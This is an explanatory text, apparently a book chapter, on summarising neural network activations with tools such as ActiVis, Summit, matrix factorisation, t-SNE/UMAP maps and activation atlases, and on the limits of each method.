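Most summaries start from a table with one row per input and one column per unit, where each cell holds the unit's activation for that input. A channel produces a grid of activations for each image, so the analyst must first choose how to reduce the grid to one number. The maximum is the channel's strongest response at any position, while the average also depends on how much of the image the channel responded to. Both discard the location of the response. For the 1.2 million training images of ImageNet and the 512 channels of module 4a, the table has about 614 million cells.

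A small invented table is enough to show what different summaries lose.

| Image | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, first photo | 5 | 6 | 0 | 8 |
| Cat, second photo | 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Car, first photo | 4 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| Car, second photo | 4 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| Tree, first photo | 3 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Tree, second photo | 5 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Below are the overall mean, the mean for each class, and a histogram, which counts how many images fall within each range of activations.

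| Summary | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all images | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Mean of cats / cars / trees | 4 / 4 / 4 | 6 / 6 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 4 / 4 / 4 |
| Images with activation 0–2 / 3–5 / 6–8 | 0 / 6 / 0 | 2 / 0 / 4 | 6 / 0 / 0 | 1 / 4 / 1 |

Units 1, 2 and 4 have the same overall mean activation of 4. But unit 2 responds strongly to two classes and ignores the third, and no image gives it an activation near 4. Its histogram shows two images at the bottom, four at the top and none between. The class means are needed to show that the four are cats and cars. However, class means don't distinguish unit 4 from unit 1, even though unit 1 is steady and unit 4 responds strongly to one cat and not at all to the other.

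Each histogram also covers only one column, so it cannot show which units are active together. A fifth unit that responded to cars and trees would have the same histogram as unit 2, which responds to cats and cars.

### Units that never respond

Unit 3 is the easiest case to spot, because its whole histogram is at zero. In many networks a unit outputs zero whenever its weighted sum is negative. Researchers call a unit dead if this happens for every input. A dead unit contributes nothing to later layers, and the gradient through it is also zero, so training usually can't revive it.

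Other units have an upper limit on their output. The sigmoid function, for instance, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A histogram concentrated near 1 indicates a saturated unit, which gives nearly the same output whatever the input. Its gradient is also close to zero, so its weights barely change in training.

Whether a unit is "always" zero depends on how many inputs one has tried. A unit that responds to one input in a million has about a 90% chance of staying silent throughout a random sample of 100,000. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measures the share of dead units as

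dead share = (100 / *d*) × (number of units with *m* ≤ *ε*),

where *d* is the number of units, *m* is a unit's largest absolute activation during a fixed stretch of training, and *ε* is a small threshold. The stretch covers between ten and fifty million tokens, which are the pieces of text a language model processes. A count based on a single batch was noisy, because it often marked units for rare features as dead.

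Counts from different studies are therefore hard to compare. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) counts a neuron as dead in a training step if it stays inactive on all of the step's tokens, of which there are just over a million. The networks were trained with a penalty that pushes activations towards zero, and at the recommended strength more than 30% of neurons counted as dead. Some of them might have activated on a larger sample. *Aurora* (2026) tested for this in Rnj-1, a language model with public weights, using several datasets of code, mathematics and ordinary text. A large share of neurons in the early layers were dead, but beyond layer ten the share was below 0.1% in each layer. More than 99% of the dead neurons were dead on every dataset, so the choice of text does not explain their inactivity.

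### Averages over subsets that people choose

Engineers usually know a model's inputs better than its units. Many keep test cases whose correct labels they are sure of, or want to see how a model treats one category of content. Kahng, Andrews and colleagues (2017) worked with more than 15 engineers, researchers and data scientists at Facebook to build *ACTIVIS*, a tool based on these practices.

ActiVis displays part of the activation table as a grid of circles, with a darker circle for a stronger activation. Each column is a neuron. A row can be a single input, a class, or any subset the user defines, such as all texts that contain a certain phrase. For a subset, the circle shows the average. To compute the averages, the program builds a second table, *S*, with one row per input and one column per subset, and enters 1 where the input belongs to the subset and 0 elsewhere. If *A* is the table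 of activations, the product

*S*ᵀ*A*

contains the sum of every unit's activations over every subset, and dividing by the subset sizes gives the averages. For the cats and unit 2 in the example above, the sum is 6 + 6 = 12 and the average is 6. The work grows in proportion to the number of inputs, and Kahng and colleagues found that it takes about as long as testing the model.

They illustrate the tool with an imaginary user and a network that sorts 5,500 questions into six types. The network puts many questions about numbers in the class for descriptions. The user notices that these often begin with "What is", as in "What is the diameter of a golf ball?", and adds all such questions as a new row. That row has no visible pattern, which the user takes as a hint that the network hasn't learned to separate the different meanings of "What is". This inference is weak because an average over a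 mixed subset would look patternless even if the network separated the meanings perfectly, just as the overall mean hid unit 2. Splitting the row by correct class would show whether the network separates them.

Facebook made ActiVis available on its internal machine-learning platform, where an engineer could add it to a model with three function calls. Its developers tested it on datasets of up to 5 million training examples. By default, the interface shows individual results for only about 1,000 inputs, which was enough for most Facebook engineers.

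In the case studies, three employees each spent an hour using ActiVis on their own text classifiers. One, a data scientist, saw that some neurons never activated and that some texts with very different content produced surprisingly similar patterns, and decided to change the training settings. Kahng and colleagues do not report whether the change helped. The sessions show that practitioners could find irregularities in models they knew. But there were only three participants and no comparison tool, so the sessions can't show that practitioners find more with ActiVis than they would with other methods.

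During the design work, one researcher asked for more detail on each neuron than an average. The team first planned to add variances and distributions, but other researchers warned that these could mislead, because summarising each neuron separately may miss patterns across many neurons. The team added a two-dimensional projection of the inputs instead.

### Comparing whole distributions

*NeuralDivergence* (Park, Hohman and Chau, 2019) uses the option that the ActiVis team had dropped. It draws a horizontal bar for each neuron in a layer and divides the bar into ranges of activation, which are more opaque when more images fall within them. Two classes can share the same axis in different colours, with dots on top for single images. Users can sort the neurons by a class's median activation, by the activation for one image, or by the difference between two of these.

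In the example, VGG16, a network that labels small photographs with 93% accuracy, correctly classifies a picture of a cat. After an attack changes a single pixel, it classifies the picture as a dog. In the last two layers, many activations for the altered picture lie far from the range typical of dogs. The activations for the original picture are mostly similar to those for other cats. An average for the dog class alone could not have shown this, because judging whether an activation is unusual also requires knowing how much activations vary within the class.

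Park and colleagues suggest that a large gap between an image's activations and those typical of its predicted class might help detect attacks. They illustrate this with only one pair of images, so we can't estimate how often such a detector would be right. It might wrongly flag an unusual but genuine photograph of a dog, because that image could also lie far from the typical range. It could also miss an attack that keeps every neuron within its normal range but combines activations in a way that no ordinary image does.

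### Counting the strongest channels of a class

With ActiVis and NeuralDivergence, the user has to pick a layer and compare rows. Summit (Hohman, Park and colleagues, *SUMMIT*, 2019) uses four steps to produce one diagram per class, each covering nine layers of InceptionV1.

Summit first finds each image's strongest channels. It takes each channel's maximum over all positions and divides it by the sum of these maxima, which gives shares that add up to 100%. Starting from the strongest channel, it records channels as long as their combined share stays within 3%. If the top four channels have shares of 1.2, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5%, Summit records the first three, which add up to 2.8%. Hohman and colleagues also considered recording a fixed number of channels per image, but decided against it because this would count weak channels when one dominates and leave out strong ones when many are about equally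 active.

The program then adds up the records by class to make a table for each layer. For every class and channel, the table gives the number of images of that class in which the channel was among the strongest. It does not include how strong the channel was.

Next comes an estimate of how channels in one layer influence those in the next. A channel *j* in the later layer receives a sum of contributions, one from each channel *i* in the earlier layer:

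*Y*ⱼ = Σᵢ *X*ᵢ ∗ *K*ᵢⱼ

Here *X*ᵢ is the grid of activations of channel *i*, *K*ᵢⱼ is the small set of weights that connects it to channel *j*, and ∗ means applying those weights at every position. Each contribution is a grid, and Summit takes its maximum as the influence of *i* on *j*. For each image and each receiving channel, Summit records the five most influential channels, and again counts these records over all images of the class.

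Finally, the program treats channels as points and influences as links, and selects the most important points with Personalized PageRank. PageRank, originally a method for ranking web pages, models a person who follows links at random and occasionally jumps to a new page. The personalised version makes some destinations more likely for these jumps, and Summit uses it to favour the channels that were often among the strongest for the class. The selected channels appear as synthesised images, with larger images for higher counts and lines showing the links between channels.

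Summit calls the diagram an attribution graph, but it uses "attribution" in a different sense from the one used so far. The links are computed from activations and weights instead of gradients, and they describe effects on the next layer instead of on a class score. Because the program keeps only the largest contributions, the graph leaves out channels whose main role is to suppress others.

Hohman and colleagues processed all 1.2 million ImageNet images and produced graphs for all 1,000 classes in less than 24 hours on a workstation with eight graphics processors. A single class takes a few minutes on one processor.

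Hohman and colleagues' main example is the tench, a yellow-brown fish that InceptionV1 classifies accurately. The early layers of its graph contain many channels for fingers, hands and people, and none for fish or water. Channels for fish bodies and scales first appear in module 4d, and even there none responds to a fish's eyes, face or fins. They then looked at the training images and found that most show a person holding the fish. They compared this with the lionfish, which people rarely hold because its spines are venomous, and found no channels for people in its graph.

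The discovery about the dataset is solid, since anyone can check it by looking at the photographs. Hohman and colleagues also write that the prediction depends on a channel for hands holding fish. Counts of strong activations can't establish that, because the channel would be active in these photographs whether or not the network used the hands to recognise the fish.

A channel's high count for one class means little unless its count is lower for other classes. In the same work, five channels were among the strongest whatever the image showed, and one of them, channel 67 in module 3a, responded to the edge of the picture. The five channels looked important in many classes until Hohman and colleagues removed them and recomputed every graph.

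### Three ways to slice a layer

Summit describes a typical image of a class, whereas *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* tries to summarise everything a layer does with one particular image. The article considers three ways of dividing a layer's cube of positions and channels, and finds that each has a serious drawback.

Grouping all channels at a single position shows what the network detects there but mixes many detectors together. Taking a single channel across the whole image keeps the detectors apart, but reducing it to one number loses where it was active. Keeping every neuron separate loses no information but leaves far too many numbers to read.

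The article makes any of these slices readable by replacing each unit's index with an icon, usually a synthesised image of what activates the unit, and calls the result a semantic dictionary. For example, the activation vector at the position of a dog's ear becomes a row of pictures ordered by activation, with one that resembles a floppy ear near the front. Other displays show such icons for a whole grid of positions, enlarged where activations are strong, or rank channels by their estimated contribution to a label.

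The article represents units with icons rather than words because words hide distinctions. InceptionV1 has several channels for floppy ears, which seem to differ in how droopy or long the ears are and in what surrounds them. But an icon can be just as misleading as a word, since the icon of a polysemantic unit may show a cat when the photograph shows a car. The article acknowledges that these interfaces rest on the assumption that a neuron means roughly the same thing in different images and that its icon shows that meaning accurately.

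### Groups from matrix factorisation

Since many channels are active at the same positions, a display can combine them without losing much. The article finds such groups with non-negative matrix factorisation. It flattens the cube for one image into a table *A* with a row for each position and a column for each channel, and looks for two smaller tables whose product comes close to it:

*A* ≈ *WH*, with no negative numbers in *W* or *H*.

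Each row of *H* lists how much each channel belongs to one group. The matching column of *W* gives that group's strength at every position, so it can be shown as a heatmap over the photograph. The user has to choose the number of groups, *k*, in advance.

Suppose a layer has three channels, and the photograph has three positions, showing an ear, some grass, and an ear in front of grass. Two groups reproduce the activations exactly:

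| Position | Activations (*A*) | Strength of groups 1 and 2 (*W*) |
|---|---|---|
| Ear | 4, 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Grass | 0, 0, 3 | 0, 1 |
| Ear and grass | 2, 1, 3 | 1, 1 |

In *H*, group 1 is (2, 1, 0) and group 2 is (0, 0, 3). The first two channels always rise and fall together in this example, so they form one group. The third position is the sum of both groups, because 1 × (2, 1, 0) + 1 × (0, 0, 3) = (2, 1, 3).

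Real activations don't fit exactly, so the program minimises the sum of squared differences between *A* and *WH*. A standard method starts with random positive numbers and repeatedly multiplies each entry of *H* by the corresponding entry of *W*ᵀ*A* divided by that of *W*ᵀ*WH*, then updates *W* in a similar way. Multiplying positive numbers by non-negative ones never gives a negative result, so groups add to one another and never cancel out, which makes them easier to read as parts of a whole. According to the article, groups found under this restriction reproduce the activations less efficiently but seem more independent and meaningful.

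With six groups, module 4a's 100,352 activations shrink to 196 × 6 + 6 × 512 = 4,248 numbers, and the user sees only six heatmaps and six icons. According to the article, any grouping loses information, so a designer has to give up some completeness to get a display small enough for a person to take in. Factorisation eases this trade-off because the designer can choose what the groups should preserve. The groups can reproduce activations, to show what the network detected, or attributions, to favour what seems to have led to the answer. A factorisation that reproduces activations well may drop a channel that has small activations but a large effect on the output.

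The groups are also specific to one image. A new photograph needs its own factorisation, and its groups may not match those of the previous one. The article proposes a way to make groups in neighbouring layers fit together, but says that a better method may replace it.

Many language models have units with negative activations, which this method can't represent. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that removing the negative values in preprocessing may distort the activations. Researchers have therefore mostly used a variant that allows negative numbers in the description of a group but not in its strengths. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) applies this variant to language models to find sets of neurons that are active together across many inputs, so the analysis is no longer restricted to one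 image. However, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reports that factorisation and related techniques are no longer the main way of breaking down language model activations.

### Clustering units that detect similar things

Comparing what units respond to is another way to form groups that hold for many images. *NeuroCartography* (Park, Das and colleagues, 2021) groups neurons of an image classifier that detect the same concept. It looks for neurons that share many top-activating images, then checks whether they are active in the same parts of those images. This check separates neurons for cars from neurons for roads, since cars and roads often appear in the same photographs but in different places. But the system cannot split a polysemantic neuron between the groups its different meanings belong to.

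*NeurFlow* (Cao, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by clustering the examples before it clusters the neurons. It cuts the images of one class into patches of various sizes and collects the 50 patches that activate each neuron most. It then sorts each neuron's patches into clusters of similar ones, measuring similarity by the activations of the whole layer. A neuron that responds to both cats and cars would end up with a cluster for each. NeurFlow then puts two neurons in the same group if they have matching clusters, so one neuron can belong to several groups.

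To keep the diagram readable, NeurFlow includes only the neurons that contribute most to each neuron in the layer above, as estimated from gradients. In most of the experiments the limit is 16. Cao and colleagues describe this limit as a trade-off between a simple diagram and a complete one. When they kept only the selected neurons and switched off the others, a smaller limit made the network's accuracy drop further and vary more. This gives a rough measure of how much the simplification leaves out, which Summit's graphs do not provide. NeurFlow's groups still depend on each neuron's top 50 patches and do not cover its moderate responses.

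Researchers can also group neurons in large language models by counting how often they matter for the same inputs, but Summit's problem with constantly active channels applies here too. Suppose two neurons are each among the most important for 2,000 of 10,000 prompts. Even if they are unrelated, they should coincide on about 400 prompts. Two other neurons might each matter for only 100 prompts and coincide on 30, when chance would produce about one coincidence. The raw count is higher for the first pair, although only the second pair shows any sign of working together.

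In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) correct for this in Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. For each of ten million prompts, they select the five neurons in each layer with the highest attribution to the predicted next word. They link two neurons only if they are selected together far more often than expected from their individual frequencies, then search the network of links for tightly connected clusters. They also remove 17 neurons that are among the most important for more than a fifth of all prompts.

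The method found thousands of groups, including a group of six neurons that favours words starting with a vowel after "an". In ablation tests on new prompts, groups of at most 128 neurons accounted for the contribution of at least one layer in 10.3% of cases, compared with 3% for a random baseline. Shilov and colleagues note that some of the remaining behaviour may depend on small groups that their method missed. For example, each clustering run assigns a neuron to only one group, so it can separate neurons that work together if one of them also has another role.

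## Mapping the activations of a whole layer

Tools such as NeuroCartography and NeurFlow group units. To see what a layer represents across many images, researchers can instead group activation vectors. An activation vector from module 4a has 512 numbers, so it is a point in a 512-dimensional space, where image patches that produce similar activations lie close together. Projection methods plot these points in two dimensions, keeping close neighbours together where possible. The resulting map can't preserve everything about the original space, so a reader has to know which of its properties reflect the vectors and which come from the method.

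### How t-SNE and UMAP place points

The two usual methods are t-SNE, from 2008, and UMAP, from 2018. t-SNE first turns the distances between vectors into similarities. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, write the similarity of vector *j* to vector *i* as

*p*(*j* | *i*) = exp(−*d*ᵢⱼ² / 2*σ*ᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−*d*ᵢₖ² / 2*σ*ᵢ²).

Here *d*ᵢⱼ is the distance between the two vectors, *σ*ᵢ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance from *i*, and the sum runs over every vector *k* other than *i*. If *σ*ᵢ is 1 and there are three other vectors, at distances 1, 1 and 3 from *i*, their similarities are 49.5%, 49.5% and 0.9%.

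The user sets a number called the perplexity, roughly how many close neighbours each vector should have. To match it, the program picks a separate *σ*ᵢ for every vector, small in crowded regions and large in sparse ones. For each pair, it then averages the similarities in both directions and divides by the number of vectors to get a single value *P*ᵢⱼ.

Points on the page have similarities too. These values, *Q*ᵢⱼ, are proportional to 1 / (1 + *e*ᵢⱼ²), where *e*ᵢⱼ is the distance between the two points on the page. The program moves the points in small steps to reduce the sum

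Σ *P*ᵢⱼ log(*P*ᵢⱼ / *Q*ᵢⱼ).

If two similar vectors end up far apart on the page, *P* is large and *Q* is small, which adds a lot to the sum. For two very different vectors, *P* is nearly zero, so their term stays small whether they are placed ten or fifty centimetres apart. The method therefore preserves neighbourhoods much better than long distances.

UMAP has a similar aim. *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes it as linking each vector to its nearest neighbours, then searching for a layout in which the points have similar links. The user chooses how many neighbours to link and how tightly points may be packed. According to *Understanding UMAP*, these two settings control the balance between local and global structure.

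Neither method uses the images' class labels to lay out the points, so if points of one class gather together, the grouping must come from the activations or from the method itself.

### A map of house numbers

Rauber, Fadel and colleagues (2016), in *Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks*, used t-SNE to map the hidden layers of small image classifiers. One of their datasets, SVHN, contains small colour photographs of house numbers, and the classifier has to name the digit. They ran 2,000 of its test images through a convolutional network, mapped the activations of the last hidden layer, and coloured each image's point by its digit.

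Each digit formed two clusters, although most people would expect one per digit. Rauber and colleagues looked at the images and found that one cluster contained dark digits on light backgrounds and the other contained light digits on dark backgrounds. They knew of no earlier work that described this pattern, although hundreds of publications had used the dataset.

The difference has nothing to do with which digit is shown, so they suspected that it made the task needlessly hard. They converted the photographs into edge images, in which a dark 3 and a light 3 look much alike, and trained the same network designs on them. The convolutional network's accuracy on test images rose from 93.76% to 94.41%, and that of a simpler network without convolution rose from 77.38% to 81.34%. In the new maps, the images of each digit no longer split into two groups.

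These gains support the interpretation of the map, but pictures of edges also lack colour and shading, so some of the improvement may have come from removing those.

Rauber and colleagues also found that a map can show clear clusters before a network is trained. They scored each map by the average share of a point's six nearest neighbours that had the same class as the point. For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a map of the raw pixels scored 89.12%. A map of the network's last hidden layer scored 83.78% before training and 98.36% after. Most of the separation was already present in the images, so somebody who saw only the final map would overestimate the effect of training. For SVHN, the same type of network scored only 20.94% before training and 67% after, so the separation came mostly from training.

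Maps can also help researchers find individual images worth checking. One map showed 2,000 SVHN training images, of which the convolutional network had misclassified only two. Rauber and colleagues looked at both and found that one was mislabeled in the dataset.

### Distances, sizes and paths on the map

The light and dark digits were easy to confirm by looking at the photographs. Other properties of a map are harder to check, and several are often meaningless. Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016) showed this in *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, using artificial data whose true shape they knew.

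In one example, a cluster was ten times as spread out as another, yet t-SNE drew them at about the same size. This happens because t-SNE uses a separate *σ*ᵢ for each vector, which expands crowded regions and shrinks sparse ones. In another example, with three clusters, one pair was five times as far apart as another, but at low perplexity all three clusters looked equally spaced. A perplexity of 50 gave a good picture when each cluster had 50 points, but none of the tested settings did with 200 points per cluster. A map of 500 random points from a single cloud in 100 dimensions showed distinct clumps at a perplexity of 2, although the data had none.

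Bergam and colleagues prove that choosing better settings does not solve the problem. In the example with three other vectors, the squared distances are 1, 1 and 9. Adding 100 to each gives 101, 101 and 109. This multiplies every exponential by the same factor, exp(−50), which cancels out, so the similarities are still 49.5%, 49.5% and 0.9%. Yet the third vector, which was three times as far away as the others, is now only 4% farther. Adding the same amount to the squared distance between every pair of points in a dataset likewise leaves t-SNE with the same possible maps. A map with widely separated clusters may therefore come from data in which the clusters hardly differ.

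One such counterpart, constructed for a real dataset with measurements of 2,638 cells, produced a map that was hard to tell apart from the original map. The order of each point's neighbours was the same in both datasets, so the proof isn't an argument against using t-SNE to find neighbours. But it does mean that a t-SNE map can't show how strong a separation is.

They also showed that adding a single point can make clusters disappear from a t-SNE map. t-SNE cleanly separated two clusters in high-dimensional data, but neither cluster was visible on the new map after they added one point at the mean of all the data. In such data, the centre is closer to every point than most points are to one another, so the added point becomes a near neighbour of all of them.

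A row of points that runs from one kind of image to another may not reflect a gradual change in the activations. When Wattenberg and colleagues ran t-SNE five times on a knotted loop at a perplexity of 2, three runs broke the loop into separate pieces. Biologists use such maps to trace how cells develop. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, found that paths inferred from two-dimensional maps can lose real continuity, run in the wrong direction or include routes that don't exist.

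Chari and Pachter argue that such maps are largely arbitrary. Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024) reply in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room* that this conclusion rests on inadequate measures of quality. They agree that the maps don't preserve distances but find that they carry useful information about neighbours and classes. This doesn't show that paths across a map are reliable, because a map can place most neighbours correctly and still join two groups that have no connection in the original space.

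Jeon and colleagues take a similar view. Based on earlier evaluations, they consider t-SNE and UMAP suitable for finding neighbours, clusters and outliers, but not for comparing distances or densities. Of the 136 visual analysis papers they reviewed, 75 used t-SNE and 31 used UMAP, and many of the papers made such comparisons anyway. t-SNE's suitability for finding outliers is doubtful, however, because Bergam and colleagues prove that it cannot draw one point very far from all the others, and in their experiments it often placed distant outliers inside a cluster.

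Both methods involve chance, so it helps to run the program several times and put little trust in clusters that change between runs. But *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) reports that on some datasets the map is extremely stable even though it reflects noise. It is safer to check in the original vectors whether two groups really differ.

### Grouping vectors before drawing them

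Another option is to find the groups in the original space and draw only the result. *TopoAct* (Rathore, Chalapathi et al., 2019) does this with 300,000 activation vectors from each of several layers of InceptionV1, taken from 300 images of each class. It draws a graph using mapper, a technique from topology, the study of how the parts of a shape connect.

The program computes the length of each vector, which measures how strong the activations are overall, and divides the range of lengths into 70 overlapping intervals. Within each interval, a clustering algorithm groups vectors that are close to one another in all dimensions. Each cluster becomes a node of the graph, and a line connects two nodes if they share vectors. For example, if one interval covers lengths from 0 to 10 and the next covers 9 to 19, a vector of length 9.5 belongs to both, so it can link a cluster in one interval to a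 cluster in the other.

In module 4c, Rathore and colleagues found a node of 381 vectors whose most common classes were rugby balls, Indian elephants and wigs. The synthesised images along one of the two branches leading from the node resembled animals' legs, and those along the other resembled distorted human faces. This makes the odd mixture somewhat easier to understand, since photographs of rugby players show both legs and faces. When Rathore and colleagues marked the same vectors on t-SNE and UMAP maps of the layer, the points were scattered throughout.

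To check that the branches were real, Rathore and colleagues projected about 86,000 vectors from the surrounding region onto the two directions in which the vectors vary most. The vectors from the branches separated from their surroundings. This is reasonable evidence that they differ from nearby vectors, but some separation was to be expected because the clustering had already selected them for being close together. The projection also doesn't show that a new sample of images would produce the same fork. The researchers leave that question open, and they warn that users may adjust the settings until the graph shows what they hope to see.

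The method also works for text. In the last layer of BERT, a language model, one chain of nodes contained both "me" and "my" and then split into a branch for each word. The dialect sentence "I was riding on me bike" was in the "my" branch. At least in this example, the vectors in that layer seem to reflect a word's role in its sentence and not only its spelling.

### Building an activation atlas

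An activation atlas keeps the flat map but replaces its dots with synthesised images. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* builds its atlases of InceptionV1 from a million random images from the ImageNet training set. In modules 4a and 4c, each image yields 196 activation vectors. The program keeps one at random, excluding those from the edge of the image, where activations can be unusual.

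UMAP then gives each of the million vectors a position on the page. A million dots would be unreadable, so the program lays a grid over the page and averages the vectors in each cell. UMAP's two coordinates only determine which vectors are averaged together, and each average is a vector with as many numbers as the originals, 512 in this module. The program synthesises an image for each average vector with the optimisation loop used for single units, which produces a page of small pictures with similar ones mostly near each other. It can also draw a cell larger if it contains more vectors.

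The loop needs an objective suited to a whole vector. Let *v* be a cell's average vector, and *h* the activation vector that the current image produces at one position. The usual objective is the dot product *h* · *v*, which multiplies the two activations of each unit and adds up the results. Its weakness is that *h* can score highly by being long, even if it points in a somewhat different direction. The atlas therefore maximises

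(*h* · *v*)ⁿ⁺¹ / (‖*h*‖ ‖*v*‖)ⁿ,

where ‖*h*‖ and ‖*v*‖ are the lengths of the vectors and *n* sets how strongly direction counts. This equals the dot product multiplied *n* times by the cosine of the angle between the vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and smaller otherwise.

Suppose a layer has two units and *v* is (1, 0). One image produces *h* = (2, 0), which points in the same direction as *v*, and another produces *h* = (3, 4), which activates the second unit more than the first. The plain dot products are 2 and 3, so the second image scores higher. With *n* = 2, the scores are 8 / 4 = 2 and 27 / 25 = 1.08, so the first image scores higher.

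Each cell also gets a label, based on attribution. For the vector *h* and a class *c*, the formula is

attribution = *h* · ∇ₕ logit_c,

where logit_c is the network's score for the class and ∇ₕ logit_c lists the gradient of that score for each unit. This is the earlier formula for one unit, summed over all units at a position. If one unit contributes 0.6 to the score for "fireboat" and another contributes −0.1, the attribution is 0.5. The program averages the attributions for each class over all vectors in the cell and labels the cell with the class it supports most.

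The attribution estimate is most accurate in module 5b, the last one before the output. The class scores depend linearly on the activations there, so gradients describe large changes as accurately as small ones. In earlier modules the relation is not linear, so the estimate is approximate. The average attributions in early layers are also very small, because a simple texture without its context supports no particular class. The article describes the top classes in those layers as fairly arbitrary.

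### From fur to fireboats

One corner of the atlas for module 4c shows animal heads, with eyes, fur and noses but few distinct species. The backs of four-legged animals appear below them, followed by legs and feet on various kinds of ground, then bare ground that merges into beaches and water. Other areas contain text, people, and fruit arranged mostly by colour. Lakes and oceans are not clearly separated in the water area, where the labels "lakeside" and "hippopotamus" appear among "starfish" and "stingray".

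The article also traces paths across the atlas, such as from a single person to a crowd, or from water through beaches to rocky cliffs. It warns that a path that is smooth on the page may not be smooth in the original space. The number of people seems to increase along the first path, but this doesn't show that the network has a direction for crowd size.

The contents of the atlases become more specific in later layers. Module 4a has one vague area for mammals, while by 4b animals and people are in separate areas. Some ideas also merge in later layers. For example, sand and water are separate areas in 4c that both support the class "sandbar", and a single area combines them in 5b.

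The article's "fireboat" example shows how attribution can help a reader find the parts of a class. If the program fades out every cell that contributes little to "fireboat", three main areas remain in module 4d, with icons that resemble windows, a crane and water. The cells with windows contribute even more to "streetcar" than to "fireboat". An area with buildings also contributes to "streetcar", so the surroundings appear to help the network tell the two classes apart.

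This account is plausible, and photographs of fireboats do show windows, cranes and water, but the plus signs are an interpretation. The program estimates each area's contribution separately, so the atlas doesn't show whether all three are necessary for the network to recognize a fireboat or whether a boat-shaped outline on water is enough. Covering the crane in photographs of fireboats would be a simple way to test this.

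### Testing predictions with pasted pictures

The article does report tests for some other classes. It compares pairs of easily confused classes, using vectors with a strong attribution to at least one of the two. Each comparison places icons from left to right by the difference between the two attributions, and uses t-SNE to keep similar icons together vertically.

Some of the icons had no obvious connection with the class. The side for "scuba diver", as opposed to "snorkel", showed a round metallic object that contributed strongly to "steam locomotive". The side for "wok", as opposed to "frying pan", showed noodles. The side for "great white shark", as opposed to "grey whale", showed something like the red stitching on a baseball, which contributed strongly to "baseball". The article concludes that the network uses the same detector for this stitching and for a shark's white teeth and pink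 inner mouth.

If the network uses the same detector for baseballs and sharks, pasting a baseball into a photograph of a grey whale should push the label towards "great white shark". In the article's example, a small baseball did change the label to "great white shark", and a larger one changed it to "baseball".

In a broader test, the experimenters took ten patches for each comparison and pasted them into 1,000 ImageNet training images of the original class. The patches changed the label to the predicted class in about two in five images. When the experimenters chose the best of the four corners and the best patch size for each image, the rate rose to about one in two. OpenAI, which developed the technique with Google, reports that noodles fooled the network 45% of the time and that some other patches succeeded up to 93% of the time.

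A patch also hides part of the photograph, so the network might change its answer because the whale's fin is covered. The article therefore compared each patch with a patch of random noise, to separate the effect of the pasted picture from the effect of covering something up. This control doesn't show whether a baseball works better than other recognisable objects, such as an orange or a teapot. Testing that would require patches that the atlas does not predict.

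The test is stronger evidence than the atlas alone for two reasons. People chose the patches from what they saw in the atlas before testing them, so the atlas must contain information that helps predict what the network does. The experimenters also changed the photographs, so the pasted pictures caused the new labels. The patches show that noodles affect the wok label, whereas the counts in Summit had pointed to a similar shortcut, with hands as a sign of a tench, but could not show that hands affect the label. OpenAI describes noodles as correlated with the correct answer but not a cause of it, because putting noodles in a frying pan does not make it a wok.

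It is less certain how the baseball changed the label inside the network. Pasting it in changes activations in every layer, so the new label may have come through several detectors or through a different route from the one in the atlas. To test the role of the shared detector, researchers would have to paste in the baseball while holding that detector's activations at their original values.

The success rates also don't measure how often an atlas leads to correct predictions. The article acknowledges that not every comparison reveals such a patch, that not every icon works, and that it tested only one network. The figure of one in two is also generous, because it counts an image as a success if any of several attempts worked. According to the article, patches that a program optimises to fool the network are far more effective.

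### What an atlas leaves out

An atlas can show only patterns that occur in the sample. The article used training images to show what the network had learned to recognise, and reported that 100,000 vectors were often enough. Even a million may be too few for rare patterns. A pattern that occurs in one of every 100,000 vectors would appear about ten times in a million, and those ten would probably share a cell with many other vectors.

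Averaging can then hide them. It can also produce a vector unlike any in the cell. If half the vectors in a cell are (4, 0) and the other half (0, 4), the average is (2, 2), and the synthesised image will show a blend of two things that never occurred together. Larger cells make this more likely, but smaller cells give the reader more pictures to look at. The article compares choosing the cell size to choosing the width of histogram bars, and calls the choice somewhat arbitrary.

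Rathore and colleagues object that the grid relies on the flat map to decide which vectors to average, so any errors in the map carry over into the pictures. Clustering the original vectors would avoid this. The article uses the grid because the several clustering methods tested produced images that looked worse and were harder to interpret. That choice was based on readability, and the grid's clearer pictures may still be less accurate.

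The parts that make up a layer's activations can combine in many ways. A layer with only 20 independent detectors, each either on or off, would have more than a million possible combinations. An atlas shows some of those that occurred in the sample and gives each a single place on the page. It doesn't show that two distant cells both include water, or what a combination missing from the sample would do.

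Atlases are also hard to compare. The same feature can appear in unrelated places on the atlases of two layers, and the article says it is hard to learn anything by comparing atlases of two slightly different models. A developer who retrains a network to remove the baseball shortcut can't see what has changed just by comparing the old and new atlases. Different settings for UMAP or t-SNE can also rearrange the atlas of a single layer.

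### An atlas of a newer model

Some studies of newer image models use sparse autoencoders to look for features instead of drawing atlases, but atlases are still in use. In *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability*, Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026) applied them to UNI, a vision transformer for microscope images of tissue. Their main dataset has 100,000 image patches from 86 slides of bowel cancer, sorted into nine types of tissue.

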